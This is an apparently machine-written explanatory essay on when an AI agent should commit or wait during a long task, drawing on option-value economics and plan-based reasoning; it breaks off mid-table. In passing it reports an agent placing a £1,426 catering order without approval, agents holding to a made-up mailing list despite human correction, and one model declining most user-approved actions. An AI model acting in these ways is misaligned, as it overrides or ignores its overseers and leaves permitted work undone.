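# How much an agent's commitments should narrow as a long task unfolds

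## What it means for an agent to commit

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own actions instead of following a fixed script. Most agents in 2026 run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A chatbot writes text that its reader can ignore, but an agent can send an email, delete a file or pay an invoice, and a long task may take dozens or hundreds of such steps. Some steps leave all later options open, while others restrict them. For example, after the agent has paid for a hall, moving to another hall costs money.

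A commitment is a decision that the agent treats as settled, or an act whose effects limit what anyone can still do. As commitments accumulate, fewer outcomes remain practical to reach, a process called narrowing. Some narrowing is necessary because an agent can't finish a task without settling some decisions. But new information, including a correction from the people the agent works for, is useful only if it can still change something.

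### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In one example, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, files the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again, then updates its plan with what it learns.

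The design goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that the model writes for its own later use. An action is sent to a tool, such as a search engine or a booking site, and an observation is whatever comes back. Each of these is added to the record that the model reads before its next step. *ReflectPO* (2026) points out that an early choice can therefore influence a later one both by changing the state of the world and by remaining in the history that the model keeps reading. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop and connects the tools.

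*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls this loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". The model has to pick the right subgoal, detect when an observation is incomplete, and stop for the right reason. The agent may also lack permission to make a tool call even if the call is correctly formed.

A task is long when many decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment must follow one another before it is complete. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls the number of these steps the task's horizon, and distinguishes it from the amount of text a model can read at once and from what a system remembers between sessions. A model that can read a huge amount of text at once can still fail a long task by losing coherence, by which Chen and colleagues mean that its actions stop fitting one evolving picture of the goal and the plan.

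A goal is the outcome the agent is meant to bring about. A plan is a possibly incomplete set of decisions about how to get there. The overseer is the person or body entitled to redirect, correct or stop the agent. This is often the user who gave the task, but sometimes an employer or a regulator. Correctability is how easily and reliably the overseer can still change what the agent is doing or has already done. It depends partly on the agent's disposition to accept correction (its corrigibility) and partly on the state of the world, because even a perfectly obedient agent cannot get back a deposit that the venue refuses to return.

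### A workshop in forty steps

Suppose a research institute asks an agent to organise a two-day workshop for sixty guests. The institute's director, who is the agent's overseer, sets the dates and budget and lets the agent choose the city.

| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Reads the request; confirms dates, budget and number of guests |
| 3–4 | Compares cities; chooses Lisbon |
| 5 | Lists venues in Lisbon |
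| 6–10 | Collects four quotes; places a free seven-day hold on one venue |
| 11–12 | Agrees the contract; pays a €3,000 deposit |
| 13–20 | Invites eight speakers, of whom six accept |
| 21–22 | Drafts the programme |
| 23–28 | Buys six flights at €350 each |
| 29–30 | Reserves hotel rooms; announces the workshop |
| 31–40 | Orders catering, prints badges, sends reminders, makes final checks |

### Commitment to a goal, to a plan, and in the world

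People use the word "commitment" for three different things here, and the differences matter when the director changes her mind.

The standard account of commitment to a goal comes from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who in 1990 defined intention in terms of persistent goals. As *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarises it, an agent keeps such a goal until it believes that it has achieved it or that it cannot. This simple version gives the agent no reason to stop if the director cancels the workshop, because the workshop is then neither achieved nor impossible. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff addressed this problem in 1991 by distinguishing strategies of commitment, which *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) lists as blind, single-minded and open-minded. A blindly committed agent drops its commitment only when it succeeds. A single-minded agent also drops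 it when it sees no way left to succeed. An open-minded agent drops it in either case and also when the goal is no longer its goal, so it is the only one of the three with a reason to stop when the director cancels.

An agent that commits to a plan commits to a means of reaching its goal. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) asked why an agent should have plans at all, when it could work out the best action at every moment. They answered that thinking takes time, and the world changes meanwhile. A plan reduces the thinking needed. Someone who plans to attend a meeting at one o'clock works on how to get there, ignores options that clash with it, and takes her attendance for granted when arranging the rest of the day. Plans can also be partial, as when someone decides to buy a book at the bookstore but leaves open the route and which credit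 card to use. The agent that has chosen Lisbon but no venue also has a partial plan.

Commitment in the world concerns what the agent has done and cannot freely undo, such as paying a deposit, buying tickets, or emailing six speakers. These actions bind regardless of what anyone believes. Their reversal cost, which is what it takes to undo them or make good their effects, varies widely, from a hotel reservation with free cancellation to a public announcement people have already read.

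Each of the three can narrow while the others stay open. After step 2 the agent has a firm goal, almost no plan and no outside obligations. It could then plan all forty steps around Lisbon without changing anything beyond its own notes. Yao and colleagues define a thought in this way, as something that updates the context the model reads but has no effect on the external environment. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode that uses this separation to let the user edit and approve the whole plan before the agent carries it out. An agent can also pay for a hall before it has any idea of the programme, which creates an outside obligation but leaves the plan open. If the director cancels after step 30, the goal disappears but the six non-refundable tickets remain.

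Older agent programs stored goals and intentions in separate structures, with rules for releasing them. A language-model agent usually keeps its goals and plans as text in its context. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) argues that a field in a task list is a commitment in the older sense only if the system records why it still stands and which event would end it. Without such a record, "Lisbon" in the notes looks the same whether the director insisted on it or the agent picked it because flights were cheap.

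### Moving the workshop

Now the director writes, "Vienna, please, instead of Lisbon." She had left the choice of city to the agent as part of its plan, but her message makes it part of the goal. The rest of the goal stays the same. How disruptive the change is depends on when it comes.

| Commitment | After step 5 | After step 30 | Work and money to move after step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop on the agreed dates (goal) | Firm | Firm | None, if Vienna has a free venue |
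| Lisbon (plan) | Chosen | Chosen | None; the message replaces it |
| Venue (world) | A list only | Contract and deposit | €3,000; 9 steps |
| Speakers (world) | None | Six acceptances | 6 steps; some may withdraw |
| Programme (plan) | None | Draft | Little |
| Flights (world) | None | Six tickets | €2,100; 12 steps |
| Hotel rooms (world) | None | Reserved, free to cancel | 2 steps |
| Announcement (world) | None | Public | 1 step; guests may lose fares of their own |

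After step 5, the agent discards its comparison of cities and makes one new list of venues. After step 30, it needs thirty extra steps, including eight cancellations, and the institute loses €5,100. The job grows from forty steps to seventy, with less time left before the date.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, offer a way to put a number on this. They define commitment, in a narrower sense than the one above, as the share of an agent's past actions that causally depend on a given piece of information. If C(t) is that share at time t, and V(t) is the value of learning the truth at that time, then

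V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)).

After step 5 of the workshop, one of the five actions depends on the city, so C is 0.2 and the news can still be worth up to 80 per cent of what it was worth at the start. After step 30, 24 of the 30 actions depend on the city, and the news can be worth at most 20 per cent. The measure is crude because it counts the deposit and the list of venues as one action each, and because it assumes that no past action can be undone, although the hotel rooms can be cancelled.

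Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks, removed one piece of information from each, and supplied it at a chosen point in the run, using four models from late 2025. On one set of tasks, 6 to 20 actions long, agents that never learned what they were supposed to deliver succeeded at least once in three tries 40 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent with full instructions. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised success to 78 per cent. Learning it at 30 per cent of the run raised success only to 50 per cent, and by 70 per cent the information made no difference. A missing data source reduced success less. Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying it helps until about the middle of the run, though the margin there is thin (36 per cent against 33 for agents that never learned it). The director is replacing a fact rather than supplying a missing one, so the agent must also undo what it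 built on the old fact.

### Too early and too late

Committing too early wastes work and locks in errors. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends thirty actions building a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. One question at step two would have prevented this. The damage grows because the agent treats its earlier guesses as facts in later steps. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, add that an agent usually proceeds without stating its assumption, which leaves no record of it and gives no one a chance to object.

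An agent's later plans depend on its earlier commitments, so committing too late delays them and can make them more expensive. Until the agent chooses a city for a workshop, it can't sensibly send the eight speaker invitations or book the six flights, and fares may rise in the meantime. An agent that keeps switching between Lisbon and Vienna does even worse, because it ends up with half-finished plans for both.

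AI Digest, which runs a public experiment called the AI Village, has watched agents commit slowly and quickly on nearly the same job. In 2025, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, a group of agents set out to gather a hundred people in San Francisco. Three of them sent eight emails to venues in 26 days and booked nothing, until the staff told them to pick a park. The same agents spent four days looking for a mailing list of 93 people that one of them had made up, while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. The group was too slow to commit to a venue, but it also held on to a false belief for too long. In June 2026 another group chose a venue on the first day, and the human organiser signed the rental that day. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), a summary written by a language model, reports that the date and the sign-up page followed by mid-afternoon. More than seventy people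 signed up, and fifteen came to a room for about 150. Committing quickly let everything else proceed, but it meant choosing a hall before anyone could know the turnout. The comparison is loose, because the later group had newer models and an experienced organiser who offered it two venues.

No single adjustment towards caution or speed would suit every model. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven models through 144 simulated office and server tasks, most of which lacked some information, check or permission. With no special instructions, Llama 3.1 8B carried out 92 per cent of the properly authorised actions but stopped at only 51 per cent of the hazardous ones. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out just 29 per cent of the actions the user had already approved and stopped at 62 per cent of the hazardous ones.

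The overseer also cannot easily settle each case in person. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. When users of Claude Code did interrupt, 32 per cent of the interruptions supplied missing context or corrections and 5 per cent changed the requirements. Anthropic's classifier judged only 0.8 per cent of tool calls irreversible, meaning that no later action could adequately repair their effects. But nearly half of the calls it classified came from software work, where an agent can often restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that books halls and flights takes binding actions more often. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* describes a networking event run by seven agents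 under three human overseers, where one agent placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and lost its email access only afterwards.

The workshop's director is in a similar position. She neither approved the Lisbon deposit nor objected to it. Between steps 5 and 30, the agent made a series of bookings, each reasonable, that determined how much she would lose by changing her mind. If it had waited, she would have kept the option value of leaving the city open (the value of being able to decide later, with more information), but she might have had no speakers. How fast should an agent narrow the options, and who should decide?

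## The value of deciding later

In the 1970s, economists began working out when to keep a decision open, thinking of forests and factories. Their theory is a way to weigh the downsides of waiting against its benefit, and waiting helps only if the decision maker learns something that could change the decision. The theory applies to an AI agent as much as to a government or a firm.

### Irreversible decisions

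The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farmland. The government can't bring the forest back once it is cleared, but if it waits, it can still clear the land ten years later. The harvest is fairly easy to predict, but the value of the forest is not, because nobody has examined most of the species that live there.

In a conventional cost-benefit analysis, the government estimates the average value of clearing and of preserving, then chooses the option with the higher average. That is a mistake if it will learn more later. Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that an efficient policy will generally restrict the irreversible activity somewhat. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and argued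 that planners who rely on averages make irreversible decisions too often. Both arguments hold even if the planner does not dislike risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the 1974 model in two periods. The government decides now whether to clear the land, then learns the true benefits, and then decides again if the land is still wild. Let D be the later benefit of developing the land and P the later benefit of preserving it. Leaving the land alone for now has an extra value that the conventional analysis misses:

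E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

E is the probability-weighted average over everything that might turn out to be true. In the first term, the government learns the facts and then takes the better option. In the second, it picks one option in advance, using only averages. The first term is never smaller, because a government that knows the facts can still make the choice it would have made without them. Fisher admits to using the second term anyway, like generations of other cost-benefit analysts.

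According to Henry's result, which economists call the irreversibility effect, someone who expects to learn more before a later choice should take a more reversible position today. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* tested this by having people choose a portfolio first and an investment later. They responded to the prospect of more information as the theory predicts.

### When to commit

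Suppose an agent has to write a report for a client and doesn't know whether the readers will be engineers (state 1) or board members (state 2). Plan A is a technical report and plan B is a short briefing. The client will say tomorrow who the readers are, but starting tomorrow makes the work late, which lowers the payoff by 10.

| | State 1: engineers | State 2: board members |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: technical report | 100 | 20 |
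| Plan B: short briefing | 30 | 80 |

Let p be the probability of state 1. Committing to A now is worth 100p + 20(1 − p) on average, which is 68 if p is 0.6. Committing to B is worth 50. An agent that waits will pick the right plan in either state, so it averages 100p + 80(1 − p), or 92. Subtracting 10 for the delay leaves 82, which is 14 more than committing to A now.

| p | Best plan to start now | Value of committing now | Value of waiting, after the delay cost | Better choice |
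|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 75 | 72 | Commit to B |
| 0.3 | B | 65 | 76 | Wait |
| 0.5 | A | 60 | 80 | Wait |
| 0.6 | A | 68 | 82 | Wait |
| 0.8 | A | 84 | 86 | Wait |
| 0.9 | A | 92 | 88 | Commit to A |

If the agent starts now, A is the better plan when p is above about 0.46. In that range, waiting changes the result only in state 2, where the agent gets 80 instead of 20. The net gain from waiting is 60(1 − p) minus the 10 lost to delay. This reaches zero when p is five sixths (about 0.83), and above that the agent should commit to A. By the same reasoning, it should commit to B if p is below one seventh (about 0.14).

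Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, derived the general rule for investors. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investor should make an irreversible commitment only if

cost of delay > probability that news will reveal a mistake × average size of that mistake.

In the example, the probability of a mistake is 1 − p and its size is 60. The rule doesn't include the payoff when the plan succeeds. If the technical report were worth 1,000 to engineers instead of 100, the gain from waiting would still be 60(1 − p), because an agent that waits also gets the 1,000. Bernanke concludes that an investor should sometimes defer a project with an enormous expected return and go ahead with one whose return is small.

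But delay often loses more when the plan is better. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of a project that costs 1 and has an even chance of paying 4 or nothing. Starting now gains 1 on average. Waiting a period to see whether the project will pay gains 1.5 on average, because the investor never spends money on a failure. Starting now is still better if the investor values a unit of gain next period at less than two thirds of a unit today.

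The rule implies that an agent's commitments should narrow as its uncertainty resolves. Suppose the client mentions that most of the readers work in the engineering department, which raises p from 0.6 to 0.9. Neither plan has changed, but the agent should now stop waiting and start on the technical report. Each decision in a long task has its own threshold, so the agent should settle some at the first step and keep others open until late.

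Narrowing may also happen in bursts. In Stokey's model in *Wait-and-See* (2013), firms stop investing while a change in tax policy is undecided, then carry out all the postponed projects once they know the new policy. Bernanke describes investors in an energy-importing economy that faces a new cartel of exporters. They may build neither energy-intensive nor energy-saving machinery until they know whether the cartel will last, even though either seems better than leaving their resources idle. Real firms seem to follow this logic in at least one industry. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Kellogg (2010) found that Texas oil companies adjusted their drilling to changes in expected price volatility by about as much as the theory prescribes.

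Many commitments are a matter of degree. The agent might write two technical chapters instead of ten. Bernanke shows that someone investing in units should keep adding them until the cost of waiting equals the expected regret on the last one. The irreversibility effect is less dependable in such cases. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions from the all-or-nothing model need to change. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails if people are unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. So an agent that expects to learn more should usually, but not always, commit less today.

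### Option value and quasi-option value

Economists measure option value, the worth of being able to decide later, in two ways, and the results can differ a lot.

Quasi-option value, a concept from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is how much an agent gains by learning something while it waits, compared with waiting and learning nothing. At p = 0.6, an agent that waits and hears from the client gets 82. If it hears nothing, it still picks A, but starts late and gets 58. The quasi-option value is the difference, 24.

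In their 1994 book on investment, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a measure that already includes the cost of waiting. This measure, usually called option value or real option value, is the best the agent can do if it may decide now or later, minus the best it can do if it must decide now. In the example, that is 82 − 68, or 14. The two measures differ here by the delay cost of 10.

The two measures can also seem to support different choices. At p = 0.9, the quasi-option value is still 6, because an agent that waited would learn something useful. But waiting would lose 10, so the agent should commit, and the Dixit–Pindyck option value is zero. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. Traeger recommends the Dixit–Pindyck measure as a simple decision rule, and quasi-option value for showing how much of the benefit comes from learning.

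Economists have confused the two. Fisher argued that they were equivalent, and Traeger credits a 2005 paper by Mensink and Requate with showing that they aren't. Environmental economists also use "option value" in an older sense, for a premium that depends on how risk-averse people are and may be negative. The calculations here don't include that premium, and they hold for an agent that cares only about the average result.

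### How reversal cost changes the answer

So far, the agent has had to live with its first choice. Now suppose it can start the technical report today and, if the client replies that the readers are board members, exchange it for a briefing at a reversal cost of r. This includes the cost of rewriting and anything the client loses because the briefing starts late. The agent gets 100 if its first guess was right and 80 − r if it was wrong. At p = 0.6, committing to A now is worth

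0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (80 − r) = 92 − 0.4r.

Waiting is worth 82, so committing now is better if r, the cost of rewriting, is below 25. At r = 15, for example, committing now has an expected value of 86. In general, the agent should commit to A if (1 − p) × r is less than the cost of delay. The reversal cost it can accept rises with its confidence, from 20 at p = 0.5 to 40 at p = 0.75. Once r passes 60, the agent does better to leave the wrong report as it is, and the calculation for an irreversible choice applies again.

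An agent is therefore justified in committing early when its choice is easy to undo, even if it is quite unsure. Ease of undoing can also change which plan the agent should start with. Suppose that turning a technical report into a briefing reduces the value of the result by 25, while expanding a briefing into a technical report reduces it by only 5. At p = 0.6, starting with the technical report is worth 82, but starting with the briefing is worth 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89. The agent should write the briefing first, even though the readers are probably engineers.

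Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, explain the same effect in terms of financial options. A call option is a right to buy something at a set price, and a put option is a right to sell at a set price. A firm that could build a factory later holds a kind of call option, which it uses up by building today. If it could sell the factory again, building also gives it a kind of put option. The call option makes the firm less willing to invest now, and the put option makes it more willing. Abel, Dixit and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*. Which option matters more depends on how easily the firm can expand or withdraw, and on what it is uncertain about.

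Dixit and Pindyck argue that waiting is valuable because the agent can still act later, not because the act is irreversible, as people often say. Irreversibility only removes the put option (the ability to undo the act later), which would have favoured acting now. An agent that can act only now gains nothing from waiting, even if the act is permanent.

Reversing a commitment can cost more than it seems to in advance. Dixit and Pindyck point out that a steelmaker will want to sell a steel plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when nobody will pay much for it. The r in the formula is therefore the cost of reversal in the bad state on the day the news arrives, not the average cost. The day matters because the resale price of equipment in their model falls over time, so a commitment that was cheap to undo at first becomes expensive. An agent that books a room with free cancellation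 until Friday should count the reversal cost as zero only if it will know by Friday whether it needs the room.

Reversal costs also give the agent a reason to stay with a slightly worse plan. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) describes a firm that pays more for equipment than it can sell it for. The firm buys when the return on equipment is high enough, sells when it is low enough, and does nothing in between. Suppose switching between the two reports costs the agent 10 in either direction, and it expects no more news. If it has started the technical report, it should switch only if p drops below 0.38, and if it has started the briefing, only if p rises above 0.54. Between those values, it should continue with whichever it has started.

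### When waiting has no value

If no information will arrive, waiting only makes the work late. In the example, the agent would get 58 instead of 68. Being very unsure who the readers are is no reason to wait unless something will reduce that uncertainty. Bernanke likewise says that uncertainty does not affect an investment decision if it will not shrink soon.

The models assume that information arrives by itself as time passes, but an agent often has to ask for it. A client who doesn't know that the agent is waiting may never say who the readers are. The downside of delay is then the burden of asking and the pause until the answer comes. The overseer knows much of what an agent needs to learn, an idea built into the off-switch game, which models whether a machine should let a person switch it off. In other cases, the agent can learn only by starting, as when it shows the client a draft.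 A small commitment that it can easily undo is then worth more than a pause.

Information is also worthless if it wouldn't change the choice. If the briefing were worth only 15 to board members, the technical report would be better in both states, and the agent could start it without asking. Weak evidence has the same effect. Suppose the client is away and an assistant guesses who the readers are. At p = 0.6, the gain from hearing the guess, before the delay cost, depends on how often the assistant is right:

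| How often the guess is right | Gain from hearing it | After the delay cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 24 | 14 |
| 80% | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| 60% | 0 | −10 |

An assistant who is right 60 per cent of the time is better than a coin toss, but the agent would write the technical report whatever the assistant said. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) formally relate the value of flexibility to the amount of information an agent expects to receive. They apply this to people who hold liquid assets or delay an irreversible investment.

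The losses from delay can outweigh its benefits. In Dixit and Pindyck's model, the cost of investing may rise over time, for example because other firms take the best land. If it rises fast enough, the firm must choose between investing now and never, and the ordinary comparison of averages is correct. Waiting also doesn't always keep the most options open, because it can do irreversible damage of its own. The OECD notes that postponing action on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. An agent that hesitates over an expiring offer can likewise lose it for good. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, warns that delay often reduces benefits gradually and sometimes misses the opportunity altogether.

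### When the agent doesn't know the probabilities

An agent may have only a vague sense that the readers are probably engineers, and it rarely knows that p is 0.6. Using a formula can make its guess look more precise than it is.

However, the agent only needs to know which side of a threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. In the irreversible version of the example, waiting is right for every p between 0.14 and 0.83, so an agent that can only place p between 0.5 and 0.75 already knows it should wait. Errors close to the threshold also do little harm. An agent that commits at p = 0.8, when it should have waited, loses 2 on average. Committing when the outcome is very uncertain is the serious error, with an average loss of 20 at p = 0.5. Waiting when it should have committed never loses the agent more than the 10 it loses from the delay itself.

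An agent can sometimes decide whether to wait without estimating a probability. In the example, the gain from waiting is greatest when the two plans are equally good, at p = 0.46, where it is about 32. If the delay loses more than that, the agent should commit now, whatever it believes p to be. Hanemann proves a more general bound of this sort, that the option value in Arrow, Fisher and Henry's model cannot exceed the value of information in the whole decision.

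An agent should go ahead with a step when it would lose less by undoing the step than by waiting to be sure about it. Here, it loses 10 for certain if it waits, but if it acts, it loses r only if it turns out to be wrong. If r is less than 10, the expected loss from acting, (1 − p) × r, is also less than 10 for every possible p, so waiting can't be better. This condition usually holds when an agent edits a file that it can restore in a second, provided that nobody acts on the wrong version in the meantime.

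The agent can also consider how much evidence its estimate is based on. Bernanke compares an investor's belief to an urn of white and black marbles. The share of white marbles is the investor's estimate that things will go well, and each new observation adds a marble. Urns with 3 white marbles out of 5 and 300 out of 500 both give an estimate of 0.6. Two black marbles lower the first estimate to 0.43 but hardly change the second. If plan A is better only while the estimate stays above 0.46, two black marbles would reverse the first investor's choice, while reversing the second's would take about 150 in a row. Bernanke proves that the investor with fewer marbles should commit less, even though both have the same estimate. The OECD adds that waiting may be useful even when nobody can state the probabilities, because it may reveal them.

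Payoffs are often harder to estimate than probabilities, and they may matter more. A study of forests in Costa Rica, summarised by the OECD, found that quasi-option value justified somewhat more conservation, but made much less difference than how the forests were valued. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a larger effect: the cost of committing before learning more was over 75 per cent of what they were willing to pay on average. There are too few such studies to say which result is typical. An agent will often do better to find out what the client would lose from a wrong report than to refine its estimate of p.

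None of these methods helps if the agent overlooks a possibility. If it never considers that the readers might be board members, it behaves as if p were 1. The gain from waiting is then zero, so under the formula it should commit immediately.

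## Leaving choices open in a plan, and when to reconsider it

An agent can begin a task before it has made every choice in its plan. In the 1970s, computer scientists began to write planning programs that put off each choice until something forced it, an approach they came to call least-commitment planning. An agent also needs a way to decide when to reopen a choice it has already made, because constant review takes time and too little makes it stubborn.

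### Planning with as few decisions as possible

The simplest kind of plan is a list that gives every action a fixed place. A program that writes such lists is a total-order planner. A partial-order planner stores less about the order of the actions and more about the reasons for them. Its plan has four parts:

- a set of actions
- ordering constraints, such as "sign the contract before announcing the workshop"
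- variable bindings, which fill in or connect the blanks in an action, such as the hall in "sign for hall *h*"
- causal links, each of which records that one action supplies a condition that another action needs

The planner begins with only the starting facts and the goals. It picks a need that nothing supplies yet and finds an action that would supply it, which may already be in the plan. It records a causal link between the two and puts the supplier first. Then it checks for threats, which are actions that could fall between the supplier and the user of a condition and undo that condition. It removes each threat by adding another ordering constraint, and repeats the cycle until it has met every need.

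Suppose the workshop's six speakers have accepted but the institute has no hall yet. Suitable halls are free in Lisbon and Vienna. The agent has to announce the workshop, buy the speakers' tickets and add the talk titles to the programme. It may announce the workshop only after it has signed for a hall and the director has approved the programme. Any later change to the programme cancels her approval.

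| Need | What the planner adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| An announcement | "Announce" | When to do it |
| A hall | "Sign for hall *h* in city *c*", before "announce" | The hall and the city |
| An approved programme | "Get approval", before "announce" | Whether to sign or get approval first |
| Tickets | "Buy tickets to city *c*", after "sign" | The city; whether to buy before or after announcing |
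| Talk titles | "Add titles", before "get approval" | Whether to add them before or after signing |
| A free hall | *h* is a hall in Lisbon, so *c* is Lisbon | Only the remaining order |

Adding the talk titles is a threat, because doing it between the approval and the announcement would cancel the approval that the announcement needs. The planner can put "add titles" before the approval or after the announcement. Here it tries putting it before the approval, and it can try the other order if that doesn't produce a working plan. The tickets need a different kind of constraint, because they must be for the city with the hall. The planner therefore uses the same blank, *c*, for the city in both actions without yet filling it in.

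The finished plan allows nine of the 120 possible orders of its five actions. The planner chooses the hall last. The agent could add the titles and get the approval before then, because neither depends on the city. Early planners used such unfinished plans only as a stage toward complete ones. Bratman and colleagues suggested that agents should also act on unfinished plans.

The causal links also help when something goes wrong. Suppose the Lisbon hall floods after the agent has signed for it, obtained the approval and bought the tickets. The links from "sign" lead only to "announce" and "buy tickets", so the agent needs to recheck only those two actions. If another hall in Lisbon is free, the agent signs for it and keeps the tickets. If the only free hall is in Vienna, *c* changes and the agent must also replace the tickets. The titles and the approval stand in both cases. A numbered list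 that began with the signing would not show this, because all four other actions come after the signing but only two depend on it. An agent that keeps its plan as text could get the same benefit by noting beside each step what it relies on.

### Does putting off choices save effort?

Earl Sacerdoti introduced partial-order planning in 1975 to make planning faster, and for years most researchers assumed that it did. Minton, Bresina and Drummond examined this assumption in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning* by comparing two nearly identical planners. The total-order planner placed each new action in sequence with all the others. The partial-order planner ordered two actions only if they interacted, meaning that one affected a condition the other needed, or undid a condition the other supplied.

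Both planners search a tree of unfinished plans in which each branch is a different choice. Minton and colleagues proved that the partial-order planner's tree is never larger than the total-order planner's and can be exponentially smaller. It can be smaller because one loosely ordered plan represents every sequence it allows, as the workshop plan represents nine. The partial-order planner takes longer to process each plan, but this extra time grows far more slowly than the saving can.

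However, a planner rarely examines its whole tree, so a smaller tree doesn't guarantee a faster search. Minton and colleagues ran both planners on 44 randomly generated problems in the blocks world, a standard test in which a program stacks blocks in a given arrangement. The result depended on how the planners searched.

| Search strategy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Examines all plans at one depth of the tree before going deeper | The partial-order planner saves more the smaller its tree is (shown by analysis) |
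| Depth-first | Follows one series of choices to its end, then backs up | The partial-order planner examined fewer plans and took less time |
| Iterative sampling | Makes random choices to the end, then starts again from the top | The two examined about the same number of plans |

Minton and colleagues think this happened because solutions cluster. One bad choice near the top of the tree can leave a whole branch without a solution, and a depth-first search has to exhaust that branch before trying another. For example, if no airline flies to the chosen city on the right day, a total-order planner may try all nine sequences of the same unworkable plan before it tries another city. Iterative sampling abandons the branch after one failure, so the size of the branch hardly matters.

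Sacerdoti gave a different reason to wait, which was that a planner can order its actions more intelligently once it knows more about them. Minton and colleagues showed that this advantage exists in principle but found little of it in their tests. They gave both planners a rule of thumb, which was to prefer the order that leaves the fewest needs unmet. On problems with six-step solutions, the rule improved the partial-order planner by 88 per cent and the total-order planner by 87 per cent. The total-order planner with the rule even outperformed the partial-order planner without it. These figures come from one artificial domain and may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that a good rule for ordering actions can matter more than being able to delay the ordering.

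Putting off more choices can also make the search larger. Minton and colleagues described a third planner that left even some interacting actions unordered. Several of its unfinished plans could allow the same sequence of actions, so it could consider that sequence many times. On some problems its search tree was larger than the total-order planner's.

An agent that expects surprises benefits from a plan that leaves it freedom during execution, but it can get one without a partial-order planner. A program can take a finished list of steps and quickly remove the ordering constraints that the plan doesn't need, so Minton and colleagues call this freedom a weak argument for partial-order planners. The agent with the flooded hall therefore needs a record of what depends on what, but it can plan in any way it likes and make that record afterwards. Until it acts, the agent loses only some thinking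 time by committing early to an order.

### Why an intention should resist review

Simple planners of both kinds assume that they have all the relevant facts, that every action works as described, and that nobody else changes anything. These assumptions can fail on a real task, as when a hall floods or a director changes their mind. But an agent that reviewed its whole plan after every new fact would lose much of what it gained by planning.

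The philosopher Michael Bratman has made the best-known argument against constantly reconsidering plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he argues that an intention saves thinking time, and that other plans and other people can rely on it, only if the agent usually leaves it alone. The philosopher Donald Davidson had likened an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given present beliefs. Bratman thinks this comparison hides the reasons for keeping an intention when those beliefs change.

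In one of Bratman's examples, someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds on arrival that tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering might lead to a different choice, but the gain from switching might be smaller than the trouble of planning a new evening. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to carry out an intention even if the person would reasonably have dropped it after reconsidering.

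Reviewing an intention tends to take more effort over time, because other plans come to depend on it. After step 30 of the workshop, for example, the agent would have to check every other city against the speakers, flights, hotel and announcement. It would have to do this checking even if it decided to stay in Lisbon, so the effort is separate from the reversal cost.

People cannot deliberate every time about whether to deliberate, so they rely on habits of noticing some problems and passing over others. Bratman judges a habit by its long-term results, and considers it reasonable not to review an intention if a good habit led the person not to. This invites the objection of "rule-worship", which J. J. C. Smart had raised against some moral theories, meaning that someone follows a rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good. Similarly, an agent with a generally good habit of persistence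 could persist in an obvious mistake.

Bratman responds by restricting the argument to cases where the person did not stop to think. Someone who has stopped to think and sees that another course is better can't use the habit as an excuse. But Bratman conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the design of an artificial planner better. Under that version, the designer's general policy could justify persistence even after the agent had reflected, so the policy would have to include corrections among the things the agent should act on.

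Bratman and colleagues had already proposed a design for such a policy in 1988. A compatibility filter discards new options that conflict with the agent's current plans. A second mechanism, the filter override, lists conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway, after which it might change its plan or keep it. For example, if the agent has booked a hall in Lisbon and receives two offers from other halls, the filter discards any offer that conflicts with the booking unless that offer meets an override condition.

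| Offer | Does it trigger a review? | What a review would decide | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the price | Yes | Change halls | The agent finds a better plan |
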